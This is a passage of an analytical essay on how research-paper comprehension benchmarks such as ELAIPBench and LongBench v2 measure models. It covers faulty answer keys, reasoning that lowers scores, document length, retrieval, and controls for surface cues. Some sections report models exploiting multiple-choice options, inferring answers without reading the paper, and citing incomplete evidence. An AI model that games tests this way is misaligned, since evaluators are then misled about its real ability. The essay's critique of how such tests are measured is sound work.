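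The benchmark's makers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), reported a lower figure in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% if one expert's objection was enough to count, which is close to FutureHouse's estimate. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since systematically verified and revised the test in *HLE-Verified*.

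In another filtered test, 18% to 29% of the answer keys were found to be wrong. At that rate, ELAIPBench would have 73 to 117 wrong keys. Nearly all would be in the hard tier, because a verifier who understood the paper would disagree with them, and they would make up 35% to 56% of that tier. Wrong keys could therefore account for a large part of the hard tier, but not for all of the near-zero scores.

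Land and Bikel flagged questions by counting how many strong models disagreed with the answer key. The same method would flag almost the whole hard tier of ELAIPBench, but their results support using it only to pick out the most suspicious 1% of questions, not to reject half of a benchmark.

### A re-annotation that would decide the matter

The wrong-key explanation is inferred from scores, so people would need to check the answer keys to test it. Outsiders could do this with the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. Its listed fields do not include the difficulty tier, but the questions a model got wrong would be a good substitute for the hard tier, since 207 of DeepSeek-V3's 242 wrong answers were on hard questions.

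Three specialists in a paper's topic could judge each option against the full text, with no time limit and the same payment whatever they answered. They would receive a mixture of hard and other questions, without labels. After answering, they would see the key and evidence and could change their minds. The explanations predict different results for the hard questions:

| Cause of failure | Specialists' first answers | After seeing the key and evidence |
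|---|---|---|
| Strong distractors | Often wrong | They accept the key |
| Wrong key | They agree with one another but not with the key | They keep their answer |
| Ambiguous question | They give different answers | They find several answers defensible |
| Mistake by the original verifier | Mostly match the key | They accept the key |

Checking the answer keys for 50 hard questions would be enough to distinguish a high error rate from an extreme one. If 45 of the 50 keys were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 79% and 96%, well above the 35% to 56% estimated from Humanity's Last Exam.

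Examining the existing model outputs would be an easier first check. If most models chose the same answer to a hard question, the question probably has a strong distractor or a wrong answer key. If their answers were scattered, the question is more likely to be ambiguous or too hard for all of them.

### Does reasoning lower the score?

Models tended to do worse when they reasoned, which Dai and colleagues call "reasoning paralysis". Step-by-step prompting lowered the scores of six of the seven models. Llama's score fell by 12.9 points, GPT-4o's by 12.2 and DeepSeek-V3's by 10.2. Only Qwen3-8B improved, answering two more questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 14.1 points below DeepSeek-V3.

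The evidence is weaker for GPT-5. Its reasoning version answered six fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 did when answering directly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That difference combines a gain of 13 on single-answer questions with a loss of 19 on multi-answer ones.

#### Answers that models changed

To find the cause of the losses, Dai and colleagues randomly chose 30 wrongly answered questions from the step-by-step and reasoning results and examined the outputs. They distinguished three kinds of error:

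- In an analytical error, the model's reasoning was wrong throughout.
- In a case of overconfidence, the model relied on what it already knew instead of the paper.
- In a case of harmful verification, the model reached the keyed answer, checked it and then changed it.

Harmful verification accounted for more than half of the errors. Reasoning models also used about half of their reasoning for checking, often in passages that began with "Wait" or "Alternatively".

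The sample is small: if 16 of the 30 errors were cases of harmful verification, the true share among all wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. More importantly, a sample of wrong answers cannot show whether checking does more harm than good. If checking corrected ten answers and spoiled five, it would raise the score, but only the five spoiled answers could appear in the sample.

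Most of the sample was probably also irrelevant to the difference between reasoning and direct answers. About 72% of wrong answers in the 14 step-by-step and reasoning configurations were on hard questions, which models answering directly also failed, so a random sample of 30 wrong answers would include about 22 on hard questions. If the answer key is wrong for some of those questions, a model that abandoned the keyed answer may have changed a wrong answer to a right one.

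In the published example of harmful verification, QwQ-32B had to identify the hyperparameters in a paper's experiments, which are settings that researchers choose rather than values that a model learns. The answer key includes a threshold that the researchers had set to 10%. QwQ-32B first counted this as a hyperparameter, then excluded it because the researchers had fixed the value without tuning it. The key is right by the usual definition, so the model had found the relevant information in the paper but was wrong about what counts as a hyperparameter.

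#### The limit on output

The test may have penalised long reasoning because it limited step-by-step and reasoning runs to 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. A model that reached the limit before giving its final answer would get no credit, and Dai and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

QwQ-32B wrote the longest reasoning and had the lowest score. It solved 27 of the 85 easy questions, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B solved 59 without reasoning. Unfinished answers are a more plausible cause of this gap than poor understanding. QwQ-32B's overall score was below the 13.3% expected from guessing because of its results on the hard tier. On the other questions, it scored 20%, compared with 14% for guessing.

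The output limit may also have affected the finding that models did not reason for longer on harder questions. If many outputs stop at the limit, their lengths will be similar regardless of difficulty.

Bai and colleagues found the opposite effect of reasoning on LongBench v2. Step-by-step prompting improved nine of the ten models with publicly available weights, and the average gain for the ten was 3.4 points. Two models that appear in both studies make the contrast clear:

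| Model | Change on LongBench v2 | Change on ELAIPBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6.4 points | −12.9 points |
| GPT-4o | +1.1 points | −12.2 points |

Reasoning models also did well there. Without step-by-step prompting, o1-preview scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-4o, and o1-mini scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-4o-mini. Because these are different models, reasoning may not be the only cause.

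The tests differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Bai and colleagues asked models to reason first and give the final answer in a separate step, so a model could still answer after a long chain of reasoning. Every LongBench v2 question has a single correct option, while most ELAIPBench questions require the exact set of correct options.

#### Losses confined to one tier

The output limit is unlikely to explain all of the losses, because ordinary models with step-by-step prompting wrote less than the reasoning models. Their losses were almost entirely on moderate questions. Across the seven models, correct answers to moderate questions fell from 582 to 390, while correct answers to easy questions rose from 477 to 478. Llama solved 68 easy questions with either method, but went from 87 moderate questions to 35.

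Easy and moderate questions differ only in whether the human verifier needed more than 20 minutes, and the models' reasoning was about equally long for both. Unfinished answers, or a general habit of changing correct answers to wrong ones, would therefore be expected to lower scores on the easy questions too. Moderate questions might contain finer distinctions that are easier to argue over, but the published error analysis does not separate the two tiers. Dai and colleagues could test these explanations by raising the output limit, counting unfinished answers, and recording how often checking turned a wrong answer into a correct one and how often it did the reverse.

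### Later results

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSPEX*, report a higher score with a different way of organising the reasoning. AgentSPEX is a language for writing workflows, sequences of steps that software makes a model carry out in order. They tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort on all 403 questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The software enforces each step of the workflow | 43.70% |
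| GPT-5 receives the workflow as instructions and follows it freely | 33.80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning from a single prompt | 37.22% |

The last figure matches Dai and colleagues' score for GPT-5's reasoning version and may come from their table. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workflow was harder to follow when it was not enforced because the model had to interpret it and reason about the paper at the same time. The enforced workflow also beat GPT-5's direct score of 38.71%, so reasoning does not necessarily lower performance on this benchmark.

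GPT-5's new score is weak evidence of how well it answers the hard questions. The score corresponds to 176 correct answers, and the benchmark has 194 easy and moderate questions, so GPT-5 could have reached it without getting any hard question right. Only a score above 48.14% would prove that a system had matched the answer key on at least one hard question.

The last model in Dai and colleagues' table is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They also used a subset of the questions in the CCKS-2025 Complex Question Answering Competition for AI Papers, but those scores are not directly comparable with the table. Results from the much stronger models of 2026 would help show whether the answer keys are correct. If those models solved nearly all the easy and moderate questions but almost none of the hard ones, faulty keys would become much more likely. If they solved many of the hard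 ones, most of the keys would probably be correct, provided the models had not seen the published answers in training.

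## How document length affects the test

Benchmark makers often treat length as a source of difficulty. Dai and colleagues told ELAIPBench's question writers to prefer documents of 8,192 to 128,000 words, and Bai and colleagues paid up to 50 yuan extra for long documents in LongBench v2. But a long document can come with an easy question. Three quantities matter:

- the length of the document
- the amount of text a reader needs for the answer
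- the distance between the passages that contain that text

In the invented paper about an image classifier, explaining the fall in accuracy requires a few sentences from the results and a footnote. A 50-page appendix would make the paper much longer but wouldn't change how much text the answer requires. Moving the footnote to the last page would only increase its distance from the sentences in the results. A question about the whole argument of the same paper would require more of the text.

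### Long documents with short reading tasks

One LongBench v2 question requires translating a sentence from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a grammar about a million characters long. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a model's work on this question. The model searched for a word from the sentence and opened 36 of the grammar's 19,000 lines (about 0.2%), then read some of the surrounding explanations and examples. Although the grammar is as long as several novels, the task is closer to looking up a word in a dictionary.

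Multi-answer questions can require more reading without a longer document. No paper in ELAIPBench is longer than about an eighth of the Kalamang grammar. One ELAIPBench item asks about SynTab-LLaVA, a method for teaching models to read tables. Its four options are separate claims about how the method generates its data, what the dataset cost, where the table images came from and how the model processes images. Under exact-match scoring, a reader has to check all four.

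The people who reviewed LongBench v2 questions did not need more time for longer documents:

| Type of question | Median length | Median time | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One academic document | 14,000 words | 7.3 minutes | 50% |
| One legal document | 15,000 words | 13.1 minutes | 53% |
| Conversation between a user and a chatbot | 77,000 words | 6.5 minutes | 89% |
| Order of events in a novel | 96,000 words | 9.4 minutes | 75% |
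| Translation from an unfamiliar language | 132,000 words | 5.4 minutes | 75% |

Reading 132,000 words at 250 words a minute would take almost nine hours. The reviewers could search within the files, and evidently did. Their times show that they answered many questions after reading only a small part of the text. The times are a poor guide to how long a full solution would take, because reviewers could give up after 15 minutes.

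### How long the documents are

ELAIPBench reports length in tokens and LongBench v2 in words. At three quarters of a word per token, they compare as follows:

| | ELAIPBench | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 5,479 tokens (about 4,100 words) | about 8,000 words |
| Average | 15,013 tokens (about 11,300 words) | 104,000 words |
| Longest | 31,333 tokens (about 23,500 words) | about 2 million words |

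LongBench v2's average document length is about nine times ELAIPBench's, mostly because it includes novels, reports, code and other long material. For its questions on single academic documents, the median length is 14,000 words, only about a quarter more than ELAIPBench's average. The upper limit of 2 million words is therefore almost irrelevant to how the benchmark tests the reading of papers.

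### Why scores for different lengths are not comparable

Bai and colleagues divide their questions into three bands by document length. These are the scores of the human reviewers and of four models that answered directly:

| | Under 32,000 words | 32,000 to 128,000 words | Over 128,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 47.2% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| o1-preview | 62.6% | 53.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
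| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.4% | 34.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.1% | 27.4% | 24.1% |

People did worst on the shortest documents, and two of the models did better in the longest band than in the middle one. The extra length probably didn't make the questions easier. The bands contain different mixtures of tasks, and some of the questions people found hardest, those about several academic documents, involve a median of only 27,000 words of text.

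Suppose a reader correctly answers 40% of questions about papers and 80% of questions about conversations, regardless of document length. If papers make up 80% of the short documents and 20% of the long ones, and conversations make up the rest, the reader will score 48% on short documents and 72% on long ones. Length seems to add 24 points, although it has no effect on either task.

Bai and colleagues recommend comparing models within each length band. Qwen leads Llama by 3.3 points on the shortest documents and by 17.6 on the longest, which suggests that Qwen handles long documents better, but Llama might instead be worse at the tasks that are common in the longest band. To isolate the effect of length, a test has to ask the same model the same question with different amounts of surrounding text.

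### What the model does not receive

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Bai and colleagues tested ten models with publicly available weights, each with a window of 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words. They cut the middle out of any document that was too long, which included every document in the longest band. A document of 128,000 words lost about a quarter of its text, and one of 2 million words lost about 95%. If the missing part contained the evidence, a wrong answer doesn't measure comprehension.

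Truncating the middle of a research paper would be particularly harmful, because it usually contains the methods and results. But a paper of 14,000 words has only about 19,000 tokens, so most single papers in LongBench v2 fit easily in the context window. ELAIPBench's papers also fit, since its models have windows of at least 32,000 tokens. The longest papers leave little room for the question and answer, though. In a window of 32,768 tokens, a paper of 31,333 tokens leaves 1,435, far less than the 4,096 that models could use for reasoning.

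Converting PDFs to plain text removes information from papers of any length. Both benchmarks did this with tools such as PyMuPDF. Graphs disappear except for their captions and perhaps some labels. Tables can lose their column alignment, and formulas can lose the layout that distinguishes an exponent from an ordinary number. LongBench v2's human reviewers downloaded the original files, so they could see graphs that the models could not. If a question depends on such a graph, the comparison between people and models is unfair even when the document is short.

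### Retrieval within a paper

In their retrieval experiment on ELAIPBench, Dai and colleagues gave models the full paper along with five passages, chosen either by BM25, which compares words, or by a method that compares numerical representations of meaning. Both methods lowered accuracy, although selecting relevant passages should help if models struggle because a paper contains too much irrelevant text.

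The passages repeated text already in the paper and added about 2,560 tokens to the input, an increase of 17% for an average paper. The experiment therefore tests whether pointing a model to certain passages helps, not whether reading less helps. Dai and colleagues attribute the losses to poor retrieval, because the passages often had little to do with the evidence for the options. Misleading passages could draw a model's attention away from the right part of the paper.

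The researchers also added text from the five most relevant web pages, up to 4,096 tokens from each. This could more than double the input, but accuracy changed little. GPT-5, its reasoning version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved slightly. Nearly all the pages were other research papers, which may have supplied useful background but could not show what the paper in question had found.

Bai and colleagues replaced the document with retrieved passages, which is a better test of how reading less text affects scores. They split each document into 512-token passages, selected those closest in meaning to the question and answer options, and put them back in their original order. They varied the number of passages from 4 to 256. Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus both did better with 64 passages, about 32,000 tokens, than with the full 128,000-token window. Qwen gained 4.1 points, or about 21 questions.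 GPT-4o did best with the most passages, but scored 0.6 points lower than without retrieval.

Qwen's gain may partly be luck, since Bai and colleagues tried seven different amounts of text. Retrieval may have helped by removing irrelevant text, but it could also have helped by recovering passages from the middle of documents that had been truncated to fit the window.

The result is even weaker evidence about single papers. At least half of the questions on single academic documents involve texts of 14,000 words or fewer (about 19,000 tokens). Selecting 32,000 tokens from such a document returns all of it in the original order, so the model reads the same text with and without retrieval. Any improvement must therefore come from longer documents.

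### Agents that choose what to read

Belcak and colleagues let models choose what to read. They stored each document as a file, and the model used commands to search for words or open passages of up to 8,000 characters. In the most restrictive version, the model could have at most 16,000 tokens in its context. When it reached 12,000, it wrote notes on its progress and continued in a new conversation that contained only the task and the notes.

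Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on LongBench v2 and on LOONG, a set of 1,600 questions about groups of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. LOONG gives each answer a score out of 100, and the table also lists the share of perfect answers. In their baseline, the model received all the documents at once.

| Test | Model | Baseline | Selective reading, 16,000 tokens |
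|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, accuracy | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 67.6% |
| LongBench v2, accuracy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG, average score | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| LOONG, average score | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| LOONG, perfect answers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.4% |
| LOONG, perfect answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 51.9% |

Selective reading roughly matched the baseline on LongBench v2, with differences of two questions for Claude and nine for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the baseline models may also have read selectively, only without the 16,000-token limit. Half of the benchmark's documents have at least 54,000 words, or 72,000 tokens. Supplying just that half once would take about 18 million tokens, but the baseline used 17.6 million tokens of new input for Claude and 9.1 million for GPT-5.6 Sol across the whole benchmark. It also used large amounts of repeated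 input, as a model does when it works in many steps.

For LOONG, the token counts are consistent with a baseline that received the complete documents, at about 170,000 tokens per question. However, the baseline models wrote little before answering. Claude wrote about 190 tokens per question in the baseline and 4,200 when it read selectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from fewer than 100 to about 8,600. The higher scores with selective reading could come from the additional reasoning, the shorter text, or both. A fairer comparison would give the baseline models the complete documents and let them reason at the same length.

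Even so, these results suggest that such questions don't require a model to have the whole text in view. Belcak and colleagues also found that most of Claude's working conversations stayed within a similar range of lengths, however long the documents were. One LOONG question, about citations between three papers totalling about 138,000 characters, shows why. The model searched two of the papers for the name of the third, "OpenMoE", found it in a reference list and read the first 1,000 characters of that document to confirm its title. It needed only a name search to find the citation.

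### The same question with more text around it

*LABBench2*, the successor to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, comes closest to separating length from the rest of the task (Laurent, Bou et al., 2026). It includes 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables in biology papers, which models answer in their own words. Each question has three versions, in which the model receives an image of the figure or table, receives the PDF of the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. The question writers had to make sure that only the figure or table contained the answer, so the amount of evidence stays the same while the surrounding text grows.

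The leaderboard for Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* gives the best score in each version:

| What the model receives | Figures | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| PDF of the paper | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Question only | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

GPT-5.2 has the best score on figures in all three versions. Given just the image, it missed about a third of the questions, and those failures measure how well it interprets figures. Given the whole paper, it missed only two more, which could be chance. That difference measures whether it can find the right figure and ignore the rest of the paper. When it had to find the paper itself, it missed another 22.

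The best scores on tables come from different models, so the differences between them reflect both the task and the model. Edison Scientific's *TableQA2 (pdf)* page allows a comparison for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5. With the whole PDF, it scored 85% with tools such as web search and code execution and 75% without them, compared with 95% for its best result with images. GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 80% with the PDF and 70% when it had to find the paper. Supplying the whole PDF therefore seems to lower scores more for tables than for figures. Some of this loss may occur because a table that is clear in an image can become disordered when software extracts its text from the PDF.

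The loss in the search version also has more than one cause, because a model has to identify the paper, gain access to it and open the figure. The best score was 85.1% on LitQA3, in which models have to find a paper and answer a question from its text, but only 36.8% on questions about supplementary files. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that models often find the right paper and then fail to get at material outside its main text. Laurent and colleagues likewise report that difficulty extracting information still limits models even when they can find papers reliably.

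### What length adds to a test of comprehension

A longer document makes the evidence harder to find, especially if it contains many similar passages. In the ELAIPBench question about the OPT models, the main trap was a similar row of numbers, and a longer paper with more experiments would have more such rows. Adding the same amount of text in an appendix on an unrelated topic would cause hardly any more confusion.

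Length does not by itself make an inference harder, and it matters less as context windows grow. The longest ELAIPBench paper takes up about 16% of Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, so length alone is a weak explanation for a recent model's mistakes.

Every question in ELAIPBench comes with evidence excerpts, so researchers could measure the effect of length by testing the same model once with only the excerpts and once with the full paper. If it scored 80% with the excerpts and 50% with the paper, most of its difficulty would be in finding the evidence. If it scored 50% both times, the problem would probably be the reasoning, the wording of the questions or the answer key rather than length. The excerpts would have to cover the wrong options as well as the correct ones, because otherwise a model could choose whichever options had evidence.

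## Comprehension or surface cues

A benchmark observes only a model's answers, so a testable definition of comprehension has to be about answers. By such a definition, a model comprehends a paper to the extent that:

- it correctly answers questions that the paper settles, including ones the paper's authors never asked
- its answers change when the relevant content changes
- its answers stay the same when only the wording or irrelevant content changes

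A surface cue is a feature such as wording, length or position that points to the correct answer without requiring any understanding of the paper. A reader who understood the invented classifier paper would not blame the labels if correcting them had left accuracy at 74%, but would still blame them if the photo collection had a different name.

### Why a high score might mean comprehension

Dai and colleagues designed ELAIPBench so that careless readers would choose wrong answers. Published researchers wrote the questions about papers they knew well, and they had to attach a verbatim excerpt to each option, including the wrong ones. Because the wrong options are partly true, a reader who only recognises a phrase from the paper may well choose one. The model filter also helps, because the three small models could use any surface cues and still failed every question in the benchmark. Comprehension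 would be the natural explanation for a score of 90% on such a test.

That explanation rests on five premises:

1. The model needed the paper.
2. The options did not give the answer away.
3. Matching words was not enough.
4. The model reached its answer from the relevant evidence.
5. The result carries over to other papers and tasks.

Together, these premises make up much of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Each premise can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own experiment.

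### Did the model need the paper?

The simplest experiment is a no-paper control, in which the model sees the question and the options but not the document. Bai and colleagues ran one on LongBench v2:

| Model | Single documents, with text | Single documents, without text | All questions, with text | All questions, without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 40.0% | 50.1% | 33.1% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 41.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% | 27.6% |
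| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.6% | 33.7% | 39.4% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.9% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.2% | 26.2% |

GPT-4o correctly answered 85 of the 175 questions about single documents with the text and 70 without it, so most of its score on these questions did not depend on having the document. GLM-4-9B scored 30.9% either way, about what a program would get by always answering C. On questions about several documents, GPT-4o fell from 44.0% with the text to 25.6% without it, close to chance, so those questions did require the text.

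Bai and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the documents in training. General knowledge or hints in the options could have the same effect, and a no-paper control does not separate these causes. The control also provides little evidence about research papers in particular, because only 44 of the 175 questions concern academic texts and the published results do not list them separately.

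Comparing two totals can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4o's gain of 15 could mean that the text helped on 15 questions and hurt on none, or that it helped on 40 and hurt on 25. GLM-4-9B may have used the documents but lost as many correct answers as it gained. A benchmark should therefore report how many questions a model got right only with the paper and how many only without it.

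Dai and colleagues report no such control for ELAIPBench. Random guessing would score 13.3%, but a model that knows the field might score much higher without reading the papers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.95%. Reading the papers would account for about 27 points of that if it scored 13% without them, but only about 10 if it scored 30%.

Small models are unlikely to score very high without the paper, because the model filter would have removed many questions that general knowledge could answer. The three models in the filter were given the paper, but they could still use their general knowledge. The filter does less to prevent high scores from larger models, which know more than those three.

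#### Papers that a model remembers

Dai and colleagues told the ELAIPBench writers to avoid famous papers, but a little-cited paper can still be in a model's training data. Of the benchmark's 137 papers, 65 date from 2023 or earlier. The published dataset also includes the full text of every paper along with the questions and answers, so a model trained on web data from 2026 could have seen all of it.

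A model that answers from memory may still understand the paper, just as a researcher who read a paper last year may be able to explain its results without opening it again. But a correct answer from memory doesn't show how well the model would read a paper that is new to it, which is what most users need to know.

A low score without the paper does not rule out memory either. A model that cannot answer from the question alone might still reproduce a summary or a published answer from its training data when given the paper's opening paragraphs. One check is to compare scores on papers published before and after the training data ends. The questions for the two groups need to be similarly difficult, because a difference in difficulty could also cause a gap in scores.

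### Did the options give the answer away?

A choices-only control removes the question as well as the paper. In 2024 Nishant Balepur's group found that four models with publicly available weights could beat chance on multiple-choice tests from the options alone. The group suspected that the models were inferring the missing question.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models. They used 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 subjects). Every model scored well above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%. Reasoning before answering improved the options-only score in 15 of the 36 model-test combinations, and longer reasoning added little.

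They then read 180 of the explanations that three of the models gave on ARC. Some relied on superficial features. For example, one model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for a pattern or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

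Balepur and colleagues conclude that a high choices-only score does not always indicate a flaw, because inferring a question and then answering it takes knowledge and reasoning. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it chose, although these explanations passed several consistency checks. The researchers also could not rule out that models remembered some questions from training.

The argument is much stronger for a general science test than for a research-paper benchmark. A student who can reconstruct a science question and answer it probably knows the subject. But a question that is supposed to depend on a paper doesn't test whether a model has read it if the model can work out the answer from the four options alone.

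The classifier item has this kind of weakness. Two of its four options, B and D, begin with "It fell", from which a practised test-taker may infer that accuracy fell. Guessing between those two would raise the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 50%. Some of the ELAIPBench items discussed earlier have similar cues, but Dai and colleagues did not run a choices-only control, so it is unknown how common such cues are.

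Rewriting the answer options can remove a cue. In one ARC question about what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

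#### What the options add to the question

Even when the options alone are uninformative, they may help a model that also has the question. It can test each one, or notice that its own answer is not on the list and try again. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this effect with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They asked questions with and without options, and compared the results using

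E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT) / k],

where A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy when the model writes its own answer, and k is the number of options. The expression in square brackets is the score expected from a model that chooses correctly whenever it could have written the answer and otherwise guesses. A model that writes 40% of the answers correctly should score 55% with four options. If it scores 70%, E is 15 points, which it must have gained from the content of the options.

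Large models scored substantially higher when they reasoned after seeing the options. When they had to reason before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance on written answers. Replacing one option with "None of the above", which was sometimes the correct answer, reduced the advantage. Making the distractors harder did not reliably reduce it, and for some models increased it. Carefully written distractors may therefore not prevent this advantage in benchmarks that depend on them, such as ELAIPBench.

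Raman and colleagues did not test questions about research papers. On ELAIPBench, reasoning lowered most models' scores, although the limit on output may have hidden a gain. The comparison would also be hard to make on the whole benchmark, because questions such as "which of the following statements are correct" make no sense without options, unlike the question about the OPT models. Raman and colleagues had to discard such questions, which made up about 40% of one test.

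### Was matching words enough?

A model can sometimes find an answer by looking for a sentence that shares words with the question. Many long-document tests make this easy because the question uses nearly the same words as the sentence hidden in the text.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that share no important words with the hidden sentence that answers them. In one example, the hidden sentence is about a character called Stuart who has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a dish of salted cod. To answer "Stuart", the model has to connect brandade with fish, and fish with being vegan. Scores fell as the surrounding text grew longer.

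Modarressi and colleagues also tested these two-step questions in multiple-choice form. With about 32,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.3 70B answered 25.9% correctly without answer options and 87.2% with them. Guessing can explain only part of this 61-point gain. The options contained the character's name, which also appears in the hidden sentence, so the model once again had a word to look for.

Options in a research-paper benchmark can work the same way. A question about why a method fails might share no wording with the relevant passage, but if an option mentions "Orthogonal Subspace", the model can use that term to find the passage without working out which part of the paper matters. It still has to decide whether the option describes the passage correctly.

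#### Newer models

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, gave NoLiMa's questions to newer models. The easier, one-step version asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-step version asks about brandade. There were 16 trials of each kind at each length, and the table shows how many the models answered correctly without options:

| Model | 50,000 characters, one step | 50,000 characters, two steps | 500,000 characters, one step | 500,000 characters, two steps |
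|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 15 | 16 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 11 | 14 | 6 |

The average ELAIPBench paper has roughly 60,000 characters, so the shorter texts are the relevant ones. At that length, three of the four models did almost as well without shared words. With so few trials, a difference of one or two could easily be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss of five is less likely to be.

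Tests that plant a sentence in a long text are, in one respect, easier than reading a paper. *One Thousand and One Pairs (2024)*, a study of how models read novels, points out that a planted sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. The evidence in a paper sits among similar sentences about similar experiments, so a model that can find a planted sentence in a novel might still confuse two rows of the same table.

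A model that can answer without relying on words shared by the question and the paper may still have relied on them on a particular benchmark. On ELAIPBench, though, the word-matching method BM25 often missed the evidence for the answer options, so simple word overlap with the question is probably not enough to find it.

A more direct check would be to run a program that picks the options whose wording is closest to some sentence in the paper. If it scored well above 13.3%, the correct options would be too close to the original text. A score well below 13.3% would mean that the distractors were working as intended, but also that the test penalised word matching more than it rewarded understanding.

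### Was the answer right for the right reason?

A model can be given a paper it needs to answer a question and still reach the correct answer by a faulty method. Researchers can check for this by asking for evidence, rewording the question, or changing the facts.

#### Asking for evidence

Banerjee and colleagues asked models to list the numbers of all the lines an answer was based on. Each of the 50 questions required two to four facts from different news articles. The model received those articles and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all.

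| Model | Correct answer | All required lines cited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 36% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

GPT-5 was not less accurate when its citations were incomplete. It correctly answered 14 of the 18 questions on which it cited all the required lines (78%), and 29 of the other 32 (91%). The two groups may contain different kinds of questions, but these figures do not support the conclusion that two thirds of GPT-5's correct answers were lucky.

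Another part of the experiment does show that models can answer correctly without all the evidence that the annotators considered necessary. When GPT-5 received only the four passages that best matched each question, the passages contained all the required facts for just 7 of the 50 questions, but it answered 29 correctly. At least 22 of its correct answers were therefore given without the full evidence. It may have guessed, used what it already knew or found the same information elsewhere in the passages. The annotators may also have listed more evidence than the questions needed.

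Listing every valid source is even harder for research papers, because the same information appears in several places. When Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar test with QASPER's questions, about 44% of the citations in one version of the test pointed to titles or abstracts. These citations counted as wrong because QASPER's annotators had marked evidence only in the body of the paper, even though an abstract often states the answer.

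Asking for evidence can also change the answer. On the news questions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82%. On a larger set of 200 questions, it lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 75% to 54%. A benchmark should therefore run each question both with and without asking for evidence. Complete evidence is a good sign that the model used the right part of the paper, but missing evidence is a much weaker sign that it didn't. Genuine quotations can also be irrelevant, as ResearchQA's lenient scoring shows.

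#### Rewording the question

A model that understands the classifier experiment should give the same explanation whether the question is "Why did accuracy fall with more data?" or "Why did the larger training set produce a worse classifier?" If the explanation changes, that would suggest the model depends on the wording.

The opposite test keeps the wording almost the same and changes the correct answer. *One Thousand and One Pairs* uses what it calls narrative minimal pairs, written by people who had read the books. The same idea would suit papers:

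- Correcting the labels raised accuracy above the level reached with half the photographs.
- Correcting the labels raised accuracy, but not to the level reached with half the photographs.

The first statement is true, because 83% is higher than 81%, and the second is false. Both use the same vocabulary, so recognising the topic doesn't help a model tell them apart. If a model has to judge both correctly, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a single statement.

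#### Changing the facts

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on the text is to change the text. Banerjee and colleagues did this by adding a second hidden sentence to the brandade test, which either stated truly that brandade contains fish or made a false claim, for example that falafel contains minced lamb. Given the false claim about falafel, a model that follows the text should conclude that the vegan character cannot eat it.

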